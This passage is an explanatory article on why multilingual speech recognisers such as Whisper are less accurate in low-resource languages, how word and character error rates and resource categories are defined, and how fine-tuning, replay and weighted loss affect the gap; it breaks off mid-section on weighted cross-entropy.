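# Performance gaps between high-resource and low-resource languages in multilingual models, and whether fine-tuning narrows them

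## How the gap between languages is measured

Multilingual models are machine-learning systems that handle many languages with a single set of learned weights. Some transcribe speech, while others translate or answer questions in text. Their accuracy varies widely between languages. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists typical speech recognition results from around 2023 and 2024, when systems got 1.4% of the words wrong in English audiobooks, 50% in a set of Bengali recordings and 51.2% in a set of Swahili ones.

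Researchers call a language high-resource if it has much training data and low-resource if it has little. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have little presence online. One common remedy is fine-tuning, or training a trained model further on a smaller dataset, chosen here for the languages the model handles badly. Whether this narrows the gap depends partly on how researchers count errors and partly on which languages they class as high-resource or low-resource.

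### How a speech recogniser works

A speech recogniser converts a recording into text. Its first part, the encoder, turns the audio into a sequence of short frames, each represented by a list of numbers. In an encoder-decoder model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, a second network called the decoder then generates the text piece by piece, based on the audio and the text so far. The decoder also picks up which sequences of text are likely, which helps with spelling, but it can get stuck repeating a phrase. The main alternative, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), needs no decoder. A CTC model outputs one character or a special blank for every frame, and a fixed rule then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, merging repeats alone would turn "dinner" into "diner", but a blank between the two n's keeps them separate.

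Most decoders produce tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary, often pieces of words. Developers usually derive that vocabulary from the training text, so it may lack characters from scripts that are rare in that text. Computers store all text as bytes, a more basic unit with values from 0 to 255, so a model that outputs bytes can write any script, though its sequences are longer. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Tamil letter takes three.

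Training usually happens in two stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of general data, which for speech can be audio without transcripts. HuBERT, for example, was trained to predict masked stretches of each recording. Fine-tuning then uses far less data, typically recordings paired with transcripts. The main advantage for a low-resource language is that a few hours of transcribed speech can adapt a pretrained model but would be far too little to train one from scratch. A known side effect of fine-tuning is forgetting. Because all the languages share the same weights, an update that helps a new language can make the model less accurate in languages it handled well before.

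### Word and character error rates

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the output with a correct transcript, using as few edits as possible, and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N for the number of words in the correct transcript,

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The character error rate (CER) has the same formula, with characters in place of words.

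Suppose a speaker says "the boat left at noon" and the model outputs "the boats left noon". The output has one word substitution ("boats" for "boat") and one word deletion ("at"). The correct transcript has five words, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. At the character level, the output has one insertion (the extra "s") and three deletions ("a", "t" and a space). The correct transcript has 21 characters including spaces, so the CER is 4/21, or about 19%.

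WER is usually well above CER because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. If every character had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word would be fully correct with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a CER of 10% would correspond to a WER of about 41%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same words, which lowers the WER somewhat, but one study's CER still can't be meaningfully compared with another study's WER.

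Either rate can exceed 100%, because N counts only what the speaker said and nothing limits the number of insertions. If the speaker says "thank you" and the output is "thank you you you you", three insertions over two words make a WER of 150%. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's paper on a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, gives the small version of Whisper an average CER of 111.7% over 76 languages of Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection of read speech. A few runaway transcripts can dominate such an average. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) compares 28 recognisers on 50 low-resource languages. To avoid this problem, it caps the errors on each clip at the clip's length, so a looping decoder counts as one complete failure.

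### Why characters compare better across languages

Word error rate (WER) depends on what counts as a word. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so the score depends on how the text is segmented. Other languages pack a lot of meaning into one word. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) gives an example of a Tatar word whose English translation takes seven words. One wrong suffix makes the whole Tatar word an error, whereas a similar mistake in the English transcript would affect perhaps one word in seven.

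Spelling conventions can also inflate measured error. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) collects pairs of acceptable transcriptions of the same speech and scores one against the other. In Māori, a single extra space in the word for "computer" produces a word error rate (WER) of 40% and a character error rate (CER) of 4.2%. An English pair that differs in British and American spelling, and in some punctuation, has a WER of 44.4% and a CER of 6.7%. Evaluators routinely normalise English text before scoring, which includes unifying such spellings. Many low-resource languages have no established normalisation scheme, so part of their measured error may come from spelling differences that English scores no longer count.

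Thennal D K and colleagues tested whether word error rate (WER) or character error rate (CER) agrees better with human readers. They asked 20 people per language to rate transcripts in English, Malayalam and Arabic, then compared the raters' ranking of four models' outputs with the rankings by WER and by CER. CER agreed better in all three languages, by a modest average of 4.75 points of correlation. In Arabic, its correlation with the human ranking was only 46%.

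CER also has weaknesses. It counts differences between simplified and traditional characters as errors, which can give a correctly recognised Chinese sentence a CER of 37.5%. A Chinese character also carries much more information than a Latin letter, so a CER of 10% means something different in the two scripts. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) points out that CER penalises confusing similar sounds, such as "b" and "p", as much as confusing very different ones, and that it cannot show how many of the errors are in tone. CER is still the more defensible choice for comparing dozens of languages in several scripts.

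### Averaging over languages

A study of 50 languages produces 50 error rates, and most papers boil them down to one. The usual way is the macro average, the plain mean of the languages' scores, in which each language counts once whatever its size. One can also weight each language by its speakers. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put both on a single scale. In their formula a language *l* with *n* speakers gets the weight

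$$w_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} n_k^{\tau}}$$

At τ = 0 all the weights are equal, which gives the macro average. At τ = 1 they are proportional to the number of speakers, and values in between are compromises.

Weighting languages equally (τ = 0) and weighting them by number of speakers (τ = 1) can give very different results. Take three invented languages with 90 million, 9 million and 1 million speakers and error rates of 5%, 20% and 65%. The macro average is 30%, which measures how well the technology covers languages. The average weighted by speakers is about 7%, which measures how well it serves the average speaker. When Blasi and colleagues applied their scale to real results in translation, question answering and other tasks, most tasks looked substantially better when weighted by speakers. The choice of τ also affects where to invest. With τ = 1, the greatest gains come from improving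 already well-served languages such as Mandarin and Spanish. As τ falls towards zero, the priority shifts to languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, and eventually to very small ones such as Warlpiri.

A large improvement in the macro average may come from a few languages on which the model used to fail completely. Scores for each language, or a count of how many improved, show whether the gains are widespread.

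### What counts as low-resource

There is no agreed line between high-resource and low-resource languages. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) analysed 150 papers on low-resource languages and found little consensus on what the term means. The most common criterion was a lack of data, though papers that used it did not all count the same kind of data. Some papers used the number of native speakers or a lack of software tools.

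Speech researchers tend to classify languages by hours of transcribed recordings. *Omnilingual ASR*, for example, calls a language low-resource below 10 hours and high-resource above 50. For text, many studies use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) sets cutoffs at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% to divide languages into high, medium, low and extremely low bands. By their figures, English had 45.9% of the archive and Swahili had 0.0077%.

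A third scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), counts the labelled datasets that two large catalogues hold for a language and uses the language's Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. It sorts languages into six classes, from 0 (virtually no data of either kind) to 5 (plenty of both). Class 5 has seven languages, with 2.5 billion speakers between them, and class 0 has 2,191, with about a billion. The scheme leaves out most of the world's languages, because only 2,485 of more than 7,000 had any resource for it to count, as *Training for the Unexpected* (Suchardt, 2025) notes.

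These schemes can classify the same language differently. Bengali has 272 million speakers but makes up 0.093% of Common Crawl in the figures of Lai and colleagues, which puts it just inside their low-resource category. Joshi and colleagues put it in class 3, in the upper half of their scale. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also uses cutoffs of 1% and 0.1% of Common Crawl, but its own list classes Bengali as medium-resource, while a list that comes with a benchmark it uses classes Bengali as low-resource. The top categories differ even more. Joshi and colleagues include seven languages and Lai and colleagues twelve, while 249 languages pass the 50-hour threshold in *Omnilingual ASR*. An average over "high-resource languages" can therefore cover only English and a few other European languages, or include many languages that most other studies would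 call low-resource.

### The gap

Let L be the average error rate on the low-resource languages in a study and H the average on the high-resource ones. The gap is

$$G = L - H$$

Most text benchmarks report accuracy instead of errors, so the order of subtraction is reversed. Some papers define the gap differently. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts the accuracy of the worst language in a group from that of the best, and on one test of instruction-following it finds differences of 18.6 to 31 points among English, French and Spanish alone. This gap depends only on the best and worst languages, and adding languages to the group can widen it but never narrow it.

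L and H also need comparable recordings. In Jurafsky and Martin's list, word error rates for English alone range from 1.4% for audiobooks to 25.5% for dinner party conversation. If one group is tested on studio readings and the other on telephone calls, G reflects the type of recording as well as the language. In FLEURS, a widely used test set, native speakers of 102 languages read translations of the same sentences, which reduces the problem.

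Since G is a difference, its change is a difference too:

$$\Delta G = \Delta L - \Delta H$$

The gap shrinks when the error rate in low-resource languages (L) falls or the error rate in high-resource languages (H) rises. The following table shows invented error rates for a model as its developers released it and for three fine-tuned versions.

| | L | H | G = L − H | L / H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
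| Untouched model | 40 | 5 | 35 | 8 |
| Version A | 15 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Version B | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Version C | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10 |

Version B is a worse model than version A, with the same accuracy on the low-resource languages and more than twice as many errors on the others. Ranking the two by G would still put B first, because it has by far the smallest gap.

Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) found that many methods for making algorithms fairer equalise two groups in part by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues object most to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group, such as the extra seven points of error in version B, since version A reached the same L without them. This is harder to establish in a real experiment, because the same training often produces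 both the gain and the loss. The loss may then be acceptable, depending on who will use the model. It would help to know whether another method reaches the same L with a smaller loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard of performance for every group instead of requiring equality between groups. For speech recognition, that would mean setting a maximum for L, whatever happens to G.

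In Version C, the difference and the ratio L/H move in opposite directions. The difference is 18 points, down from 35 in the untouched model, but the ratio has risen from 8 to 10 because errors fell by half on the low-resource languages and by 60% on the high-resource ones. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in H when H is low. A drop from 2% to 1% doubles it, though few readers of the transcripts would notice the improvement. For someone correcting transcripts by hand, the difference is probably more useful because it is the number of extra errors to fix per hundred words or characters. Neither number alone is enough to recover L and H, and a claim to have narrowed the gap needs both error rates, before and after.

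## Whisper: how far low-resource languages lag, and why

OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech in dozens of languages. Its developers published the hours of training audio for each language, so readers can compare the amount of training data in a language with Whisper's performance in it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They collected about 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying transcripts from the internet, filtered out the worst pairs, and trained an encoder-decoder model to reproduce the text.

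### The training data

English speech with English transcripts makes up 438,218 hours, or 65%, of Whisper's training data. Another 18% pairs speech in other languages with English translations. That leaves 117,113 hours, or 17%, for learning to transcribe 74 other languages.

Those hours are also unevenly spread. Sixteen languages have more than 1,000 hours each, from Indonesian (1,014) to Chinese (23,446), and together they account for 94% of the non-English transcription data. Another 25 languages have less than ten hours each and about 50 hours in total. Swahili has 5.4 hours, Bengali 1.3 and Lao 0.1. Radford and colleagues attribute the imbalance to their collection method, which drew mostly on English-centric parts of the internet.

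### The size of the gap

FLEURS allows the fairest comparison between languages because its sentences have the same content in every language. The table below groups Whisper large-v2's published FLEURS scores by hours of transcribed training speech. Large-v2 is an improved version of the original large model.

| Training hours in the language | Languages | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 17 | 7.1% |
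| 10 to 1,000 | 32 | 20.3% |
| Under 10 | 19 | 75.9% |
| None listed | 13 | 99.4% |

The gap in average WER between high-resource languages (over 1,000 hours of training data) and low-resource languages (under ten) is about 69 points. Individual languages vary a lot around these averages. Galician, with 8.9 hours, has a WER of only 15.4%, probably because it is close to Portuguese and Spanish. Thirteen languages have a WER above 100%. The scores for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese are effectively character error rates, because these languages do not put spaces between words.

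OpenAI's later large-v3 model was trained on about 5 million hours of audio. *Omnilingual ASR* re-evaluated it and found an average character error rate (CER) of 2.0% on eight languages of Multilingual LibriSpeech (MLS), 22.6% on 81 languages of FLEURS and 55.6% on 76 languages of Common Voice. The recordings also differ, so language alone doesn't explain the rise from 2.0% to 55.6%. MLS contains audiobooks in eight high-resource European languages, while Common Voice contains clips that volunteers recorded on their own equipment.

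The Common Voice average is also unstable. On the development set, a separate sample of recordings in the same 76 languages, large-v3 has an average CER of 27.3%, less than half the test figure. Since the languages are the same, the difference must have another cause, possibly a few runaway transcripts.

### Error against hours

Radford and colleagues plotted each language's WER on FLEURS against its training hours on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. The squared correlation was 0.83, so training hours account for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of WER. On the fitted line, WER halves each time the training data grows 16-fold, which makes WER proportional to the number of hours to the power −1/4.

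Take Swahili, which has 5.4 hours and a WER of 39.3%. A line with this slope that passes through Swahili's score is

$$\mathrm{WER}(h) = 39.3 \times \left(\frac{5.4}{h}\right)^{1/4}$$

With 16 times as much data, or about 86 hours, the predicted WER for Swahili is 19.7%. Another 16-fold increase, to about 1,380 hours, would lower it to 9.8%. The same formula gives a rough prediction for other languages.

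| Language | Hours | Predicted WER | Measured WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 136 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Finnish | 1,066 | 10.5% | 9.7% |
| Hebrew | 688 | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| Korean | 7,993 | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Chinese | 23,446 | 4.8% | 14.7% |
| Telugu | 4.3 | 41.6% | 99.0% |

Radford and colleagues name Hebrew, Korean, Chinese and Telugu as some of the largest outliers among languages that do worse than the trend line predicts. All four have distinctive scripts and are only distantly related, if at all, to the Indo-European languages that dominate the training data. They suggest three possible reasons but do not test them: less transfer from other languages, a token vocabulary that suits these languages poorly, and differences in data quality.

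The fit suggests that sixteen times as much training data would halve a language's word error rate. For the 25 languages with under ten hours each, that would take about 750 extra hours in total, or roughly 0.1% of Whisper's training set. Reaching high-resource accuracy looks much harder. Bringing Swahili's error rate down to 5% would take about 20,600 hours by the same fit, nearly as much as Whisper had for Chinese.

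### Is it really the hours?

The fit compares different languages, so by itself it can't show that more hours of transcribed audio would improve results for any one of them. Languages with a lot of transcribed audio online also tend to have settled spelling, better recordings and related languages with plenty of data.

In an experiment that comes closer to a causal test, Radford and colleagues trained the same medium-sized model on random fractions of the Whisper dataset. Its average WER on the non-English part of FLEURS was 92.4% with 3,405 hours, 36.4% with 54,486 hours and 29.2% with the full 681,070 hours. More data clearly reduced errors, but the data for every language grew together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a language's own hours from the effect of other languages' hours. The returns also diminished, as the last step multiplied the data by 12.5 but cut errors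 by only a fifth, when a quarter-power law would have cut them by almost half. Radford and colleagues say that either the model needed longer training and more capacity, or adding data would soon stop helping.

The strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning Whisper on speech in the language itself. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) presents recordings of people describing pictures in 19 African languages. Without fine-tuning, large-v3 had an average WER of 122.5% on these recordings. Fine-tuning a separate copy on each language reduced the average to 51.2%. A shortage of suitable transcribed speech therefore caused a large part of the failure.

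Not all of the training speech has to be transcribed, though. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), a CTC recogniser described in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), learned first from about 500,000 hours of untranscribed audio and then from only 44,700 hours of transcribed speech. It made 58% fewer word errors than Whisper on 54 FLEURS languages. The comparison somewhat favours MMS because, as Diack and colleagues point out, Meta trained it on the training portion of FLEURS, while Whisper had seen none of it. MMS also used separate language models to help produce its transcripts. Even so, a version trained on about 3,000 transcribed hours beat Whisper by a similar margin, which suggests that the amount of transcribed speech is not all that matters.

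Counts of training hours can also be wrong. Whisper's translation data supposedly included 9,000 hours of Welsh, more than it had for French or Spanish. Radford and colleagues found that most of it was English audio with English captions, which their language detector had labelled as Welsh. The squared correlation between hours and translation quality is only 0.24, and they suspect that errors like this partly explain the low figure.

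### Vocabulary and script

Whisper's decoder outputs tokens from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 entries, built with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a body of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats the search and merge until the vocabulary is full. Common words in well-represented languages end up as single tokens, but the bytes that make up a letter in a rare script may never be merged, so the decoder has to output the letter one byte at a time.

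OpenAI rebuilt the vocabulary for the multilingual models, since the original one came from English text, but kept it the same size. Whisper can therefore write any script in principle, but an Amharic letter takes three bytes, and the decoder has to get all three right. Diack and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on Amharic recordings and found that 55.6% of its Amharic transcripts contained the replacement symbol that computers show for invalid bytes. Its WER on Amharic was still 93.1%. MMS, which outputs whole characters, reached 47.6% with the same data. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the vocabulary, but the invalid bytes are direct evidence that it causes some of the errors.

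It is less clear that the vocabulary explains much of the gap in general. Tamil letters also take three bytes, yet Tamil falls exactly where the Swahili line predicts. Neither the type of script nor the hours of training data can explain why large-v2 has a WER of 37.0% on Kannada and 99.0% on Telugu, since the two languages are related and have similar scripts and similar amounts of training data (3.8 and 4.3 hours).

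Whisper often seems to go from near-total failure to usable output from one model size or version to the next. On Hindi, WER was 101.1% for the "base" model and 38.4% for the next size up. On Kannada, it was 69.8% for the original large model and 37.0% for large-v2. One possible explanation for these sudden drops is that the weaker model was writing in the wrong script or language and the stronger one was not.

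Wrong scripts are common. When Diack and colleagues ran large-v3 on Amharic without fine-tuning, 50.8% of the transcripts were in the wrong script and 49.2% were hallucinations (text unrelated to the audio). Amharic is not listed among the languages in the original Whisper's transcription data. Diack and colleagues let Whisper detect the language automatically, but specifying it doesn't reliably solve the problem. *The Limits of Data Scaling* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 65 languages, each specified in advance, in which 16 still had a character error rate above 30%, mostly because Whisper used the wrong script or language. For example, it transcribed Amharic in Latin letters and Lao as Thai.

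Languages that share a script with a larger neighbour seem to lag less. Marathi and Nepali, which use the same Devanagari script as Hindi, have 0.6 hours each and WERs of 38.3% and 47.1%. Malayalam and Georgian have about as many hours but scripts of their own, and their WERs are both above 100%. This is only a correlation, and Marathi and Nepali are also related to Hindi, so similar words and sounds could be helping as much as the script.

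A transcript in the wrong alphabet can have an error rate near 100% even if it represents the sounds quite well, because almost every character is wrong. The error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the model recognized none of the speech or recognized a fair amount and wrote it in the wrong alphabet.

### Repetition loops

When the audio provides little usable information, Whisper's decoder can rely mostly on the text it has already generated, and each repetition of a phrase then makes another more likely. Radford and colleagues listed these repetition loops, along with hallucinations, among the errors that persisted as they made the model larger.

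*WaxalNet* (2026), a benchmark of recognisers on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, measured how often transcripts get stuck in loops, repeating the same text over and over. Annotators found loops in 14 of the languages. One transcript of a Soga recording started correctly and then repeated "emiti" more than 100 times. An automatic count found loops in 1.2% of transcripts from Whisper's smallest model and 0.6% from a larger one. CTC models produced almost none, because their output has to stop when the recording does.

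Even a 1% rate of loops can raise WER considerably. If every clip contains 20 words and one clip in a hundred ends with 200 extra ones, the average is two insertions per clip, which raises the overall WER by ten points. A similar effect may explain the results in *Google USM* (2023), a paper on Google's own multilingual recogniser. It reports that Whisper hallucinated in many languages on YouTube audio, with WERs above 100%.

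Loops also occur in high-resource languages. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) gathered 102 recordings that tend to trigger them, all in English or Japanese. It also observed loops when speakers switched between languages and when the audio was noisy or unclear. The paper traced much of the behaviour to one small component of the decoder, and intervening on that component, one of 640 of its kind, suppressed 78.1% of the repetition. Whisper large-v3 also writes text for 40.3% of recordings that contain no speech, according to earlier work cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

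The weakness is therefore in the decoder, whatever the language. Low-resource speech probably triggers it more often, since Whisper's predictions are less certain for that speech. But *WaxalNet* covers only African languages and *Beyond Transcription* covers only English and Japanese, so neither can show how much more often it happens.

### Recordings and spelling

The type of recording affects error rates in low-resource languages, as it does in English. Across six African languages that appear in both FLEURS and the WAXAL collection, large-v3 without fine-tuning has an average error rate of 104.7% on the read sentences in FLEURS and 122.9% on the spontaneous descriptions in WAXAL.

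Narrow training data is a separate problem, and Diack and colleagues measured its effect in MMS, not Whisper. They trained one set of adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on WAXAL and another on FLEURS, then tested each on both collections. Training on one collection and testing on the other raised WER by six or seven points on average, which is small next to a gap of 69 points. Whisper's few hours in a language like Lao could easily come from a handful of speakers or a single website, but the published totals don't show whether they do.

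Unsettled spelling also raises measured error, and Whisper's scoring handles it much better in English. OpenAI's normalisation of English text cut measured WER by up to half on several datasets. Radford and colleagues lacked the linguistic knowledge to do the same for every language, so the others get a short list of generic rules. One rule replaces combining marks with spaces. Hindi, Tamil and many other South Asian languages write most of their vowels with such marks, so the scorer removes those vowels and splits words where they stood. This may hide some errors and create others, so there is reason to treat the published scores for these languages with caution.

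Amharic has several letters that now share the same sound, so a word can have more than one plausible spelling. *Whispering in Amharic* (2025) treated these letters as equivalent when scoring its fine-tuned Whisper models, and the error rates fell.

Spelling can't explain most of the gap, however. In WAXAL, pairs of expert transcribers working on the same recordings differed in 4.8% of characters on average, counting disagreements of every kind, not just spelling. Without fine-tuning, large-v3 had a CER of 69.8% on the same collection. Spelling variation matters more for more accurate models. After fine-tuning, MMS had a CER of 12.2%, and a sizeable share of its remaining errors could be legitimate alternative spellings.

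### Inside the decoder

An error rate reflects only the tokens the decoder chose. In *Beyond WER*, Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025) also looked at the other candidate tokens. They used large-v2 to transcribe about ten minutes of Common Voice recordings in each of 20 languages, specifying the correct language. They then went through each transcript and recorded the decoder's 50 most probable candidates for each token.

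The study sorts languages by their hours in Whisper's training data. Its high-resource group runs from Turkish (4,333 hours) to German (13,344), its medium group from Norwegian (266) to Italian (2,585), and its low-resource group from Basque (21) to Welsh (73). It leaves out English because the language's enormous training set would have distorted the comparison.

Liang and colleagues calculated four measures for each language:

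- The average rank of the correct token among the candidates. A correct token that was missing from the top 50, or that the transcript left out, counted as rank 51.
- Confidence, the average probability that the decoder gave to the token it chose.
- Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates.
- Diversity, the number of different tokens among the runners-up divided by the total number of runners-up.

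With *p*ᵢ for the probability of candidate *i*, rescaled so that the 50 add up to one, the entropy at a given step is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{50} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 2 bits if the decoder gives four candidates equal probability, and about 0.24 bits if it gives one candidate 97% and the other three 1% each.

In languages with more hours of training data, the correct token ranked higher, confidence was higher, entropy was lower and the alternative tokens were more varied. All four relationships were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

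These correlations probably describe the gap more than they explain it. A model would be expected to be less confident in a language where it makes more mistakes, whatever causes them. The rank measure adds some information, because the correct token tended to rank very high in Estonian and Azerbaijani, yet neither language had an especially low WER. Liang and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over a sentence in these languages. If so, using context better might help more than choosing better between individual tokens.

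They also compared which tokens the decoder considered in each language. Related languages such as Spanish, French and Italian tended to group together. So did Welsh, Lithuanian, Latvian and Basque. The paper interprets this second group as a sign that Whisper falls back on generic patterns when it has had little training data in a language. The evidence for this is weak, because Lithuanian and Latvian are close relatives, so their similarity is expected, and the paper elsewhere describes Basque as an outlier.

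The study is also limited to languages written in the Latin script, because in pilot tests Whisper often used Latin letters to transcribe languages written in other scripts. It excludes languages with a WER above 60%, and none of those included has fewer than 21 hours of training data. Its results therefore apply to languages that Whisper handles with difficulty, but may not hold for those where it fails.

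The same team's *The Limits of Data Scaling* extended the work to 49 languages in several scripts, with up to two hours of audio each. It counted the different tokens that appeared among the decoder's candidates. This count was only weakly correlated with training hours (0.18, not significant), while the writing system accounted for 63% of the variation. Languages in the Latin script had about 22,900 different candidate tokens on average, compared with about 10,400 for those in the Arabic script. Within the Latin script, languages with more training data had slightly longer tokens. These results suggest that the vocabulary is uneven across scripts, but the study did not test whether this causes errors.

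### Newer recognisers

Several models have since outperformed Whisper, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) lists some of the published comparisons. Canary-1B-v2 has an average WER of 8.1% on the 25 mostly European languages it covers, against 9.9% for large-v3. Meta's SeamlessM4T made 45% fewer errors than large-v2 across 77 languages of FLEURS. Whisper still influences other models, such as Distil-Whisper, which was trained on Whisper's transcripts and may have picked up some of the same faults.

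The largest *Omnilingual ASR* model has an average CER of 5.6% on the 81 FLEURS languages, compared with 22.6% for Whisper large-v3, and it does better in 65 of them. On the eight high-resource languages of MLS, Whisper is slightly better, with a CER of 2.0% compared with 2.4%. The newer model's advantage therefore comes mainly from languages that Whisper handled badly.

Low-resource languages also lag in other models, though the worst-served ones are not always the same as in Whisper. Diack and colleagues tested MMS without fine-tuning on the 17 WAXAL languages it supports and found an average WER of 51.2%, far better than Whisper's but still about one error for every two words. Tigrinya was among the worst languages for both models. Sidama was near the bottom for Whisper, with a WER of 144.2%, but third best for MMS, with 34.2%. Newer models are not always better, either. Google's Gemma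 3n, a 2025 language model that accepts audio, had an average WER of 98.1% on the 19 languages before fine-tuning.

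## Fine-tuning on a few languages while keeping English accurate

Diack and colleagues more than halved Whisper's error rate on African languages by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each one. The Amharic copy doesn't have to transcribe English, so it doesn't matter if its English gets worse. *BuzzASR* (2026) extends this approach to 102 languages, including 19 that Whisper does not officially support. The drawback is that someone has to maintain a hundred models and know the language of a recording before choosing one.

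A single model for all languages avoids these problems, but fine-tuning it for Lingala or Galician can make it less accurate in English.

### Why forgetting happens

A model's loss measures how far its predictions are from the correct transcripts. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new data by changing the weights in many small steps. With θ for the weights, η for the learning rate (which sets the size of the step) and *g*_new for the gradient of the new language's loss, one step is

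$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$$

English relies on the same weights, so its loss changes too. For a small step, the change is approximately

$$L_{\text{Eng}}(\theta') - L_{\text{Eng}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{Eng}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the gradients of the English loss and the new-language loss point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on the new language also lowers the English loss, which is called transfer. The English loss rises if the gradients point in opposing directions, and this is called forgetting. The new-language loss does not penalise forgetting, so training continues even as English gets worse.

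The approximation holds only for small steps. In a language the model already knows well, the loss is near its minimum and the gradient is close to zero, so one step does little harm. But thousands of steps can move the weights far from that minimum, and moving far in almost any direction raises the loss. A low learning rate or a short training run therefore limits forgetting, though it also limits how much the model learns. In one of its set-ups, *BuzzASR* trains Whisper's encoder at 0.3 times the decoder's learning rate to preserve what the encoder has learned about speech sounds.

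Other common remedies are replay, which adds languages the model was already trained on to the fine-tuning data; a weighted loss, which changes how much each language counts; and adapters, which limit the weights that can change.

### Replay

Suppose a share ρ of the fine-tuning data is English. The average step now follows a mixture of the two gradients, and the change in the English loss becomes

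$$-\eta\left[(1-\rho)\; g_{\text{Eng}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \rho\, \lVert g_{\text{Eng}} \rVert^2\right]$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative, so it always pushes the English loss down. It also grows as the model gets worse at English, because the English gradient gets larger, so even a small share of replayed data can help.

Ideally, replay would reuse the original training data, but OpenAI has not released Whisper's. Researchers substitute public recordings, often read speech from Common Voice. These are less varied than the original audio, and training on them can bias the model towards read speech, even in the languages that replay is supposed to protect.

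In *Noise-Robust Multilingual Speech Recognition and the Tatar Speech Corpus*, Mussakhojayeva, Gilmullin and colleagues (2024) used replay to build Söyle, a version of Whisper. They fine-tuned Whisper on 11 Turkic languages together with the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They used Common Voice recordings for all 17 languages and added larger collections for Kazakh, Tatar, Turkish and Uzbek. The Tatar collection was new, and the first large one that anyone can download. The paper's abstract reports high performance for both groups of languages, but that doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model less accurate in English.

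*Multilingual Automatic Speech Recognition Interface for Typing*, by Makhataeva, Atymtay and colleagues, describes a later model from the same Kazakh institute. The model is a version of Whisper large-v3-turbo fine-tuned on Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. The paper gives word error rates before and after fine-tuning for three of these languages.

| Language | Hours of fine-tuning data | Untouched model | Fine-tuned model |
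|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 1,100 | 21.55% | 8.84% |
| Russian | 291 | 5.89% | 6.15% |
| English | 3,758 | 5.15% | 5.82% |

The gap between Kazakh and the average of Russian and English shrank from 16.0 points to 2.9. Better Kazakh accounts for all but half a point of that, and the rest came from worse Russian and English. The model makes 13% more errors in English than before, even though English made up about two thirds of the training audio. Replay on this scale evidently doesn't guarantee that a language keeps its accuracy. The narrower range of the Common Voice recordings may partly explain the loss in English.

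This experiment used about 1,100 hours of transcribed Kazakh speech, far above the usual thresholds for a low-resource language. The result is good evidence of what a large national collection can do, but weak evidence about languages with only five or ten hours. Makhataeva and colleagues also asked 38 people to dictate short texts in Kazakh, Russian and English. They found no statistically significant difference in error rates between the three languages, though a study of that size could easily miss a small one.

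### Weighting the loss

Piñeiro-Martín, García-Mateo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Cross-entropy for Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Speech Recognition*, combined replay with a loss that gives extra weight to the low-resource language. Whisper's usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A correct token with a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 10% adds 2.30. The weighted version multiplies this by a number that depends on the language:

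$$\mathcal{L}(y,p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_k\, y_i \log p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The weight *w*ₖ for a sentence in language *k* is 1 if the language is high-resource and at least 1 if it is the low-resource one. Doubling a sentence's weight has roughly the same effect as including the sentence twice.

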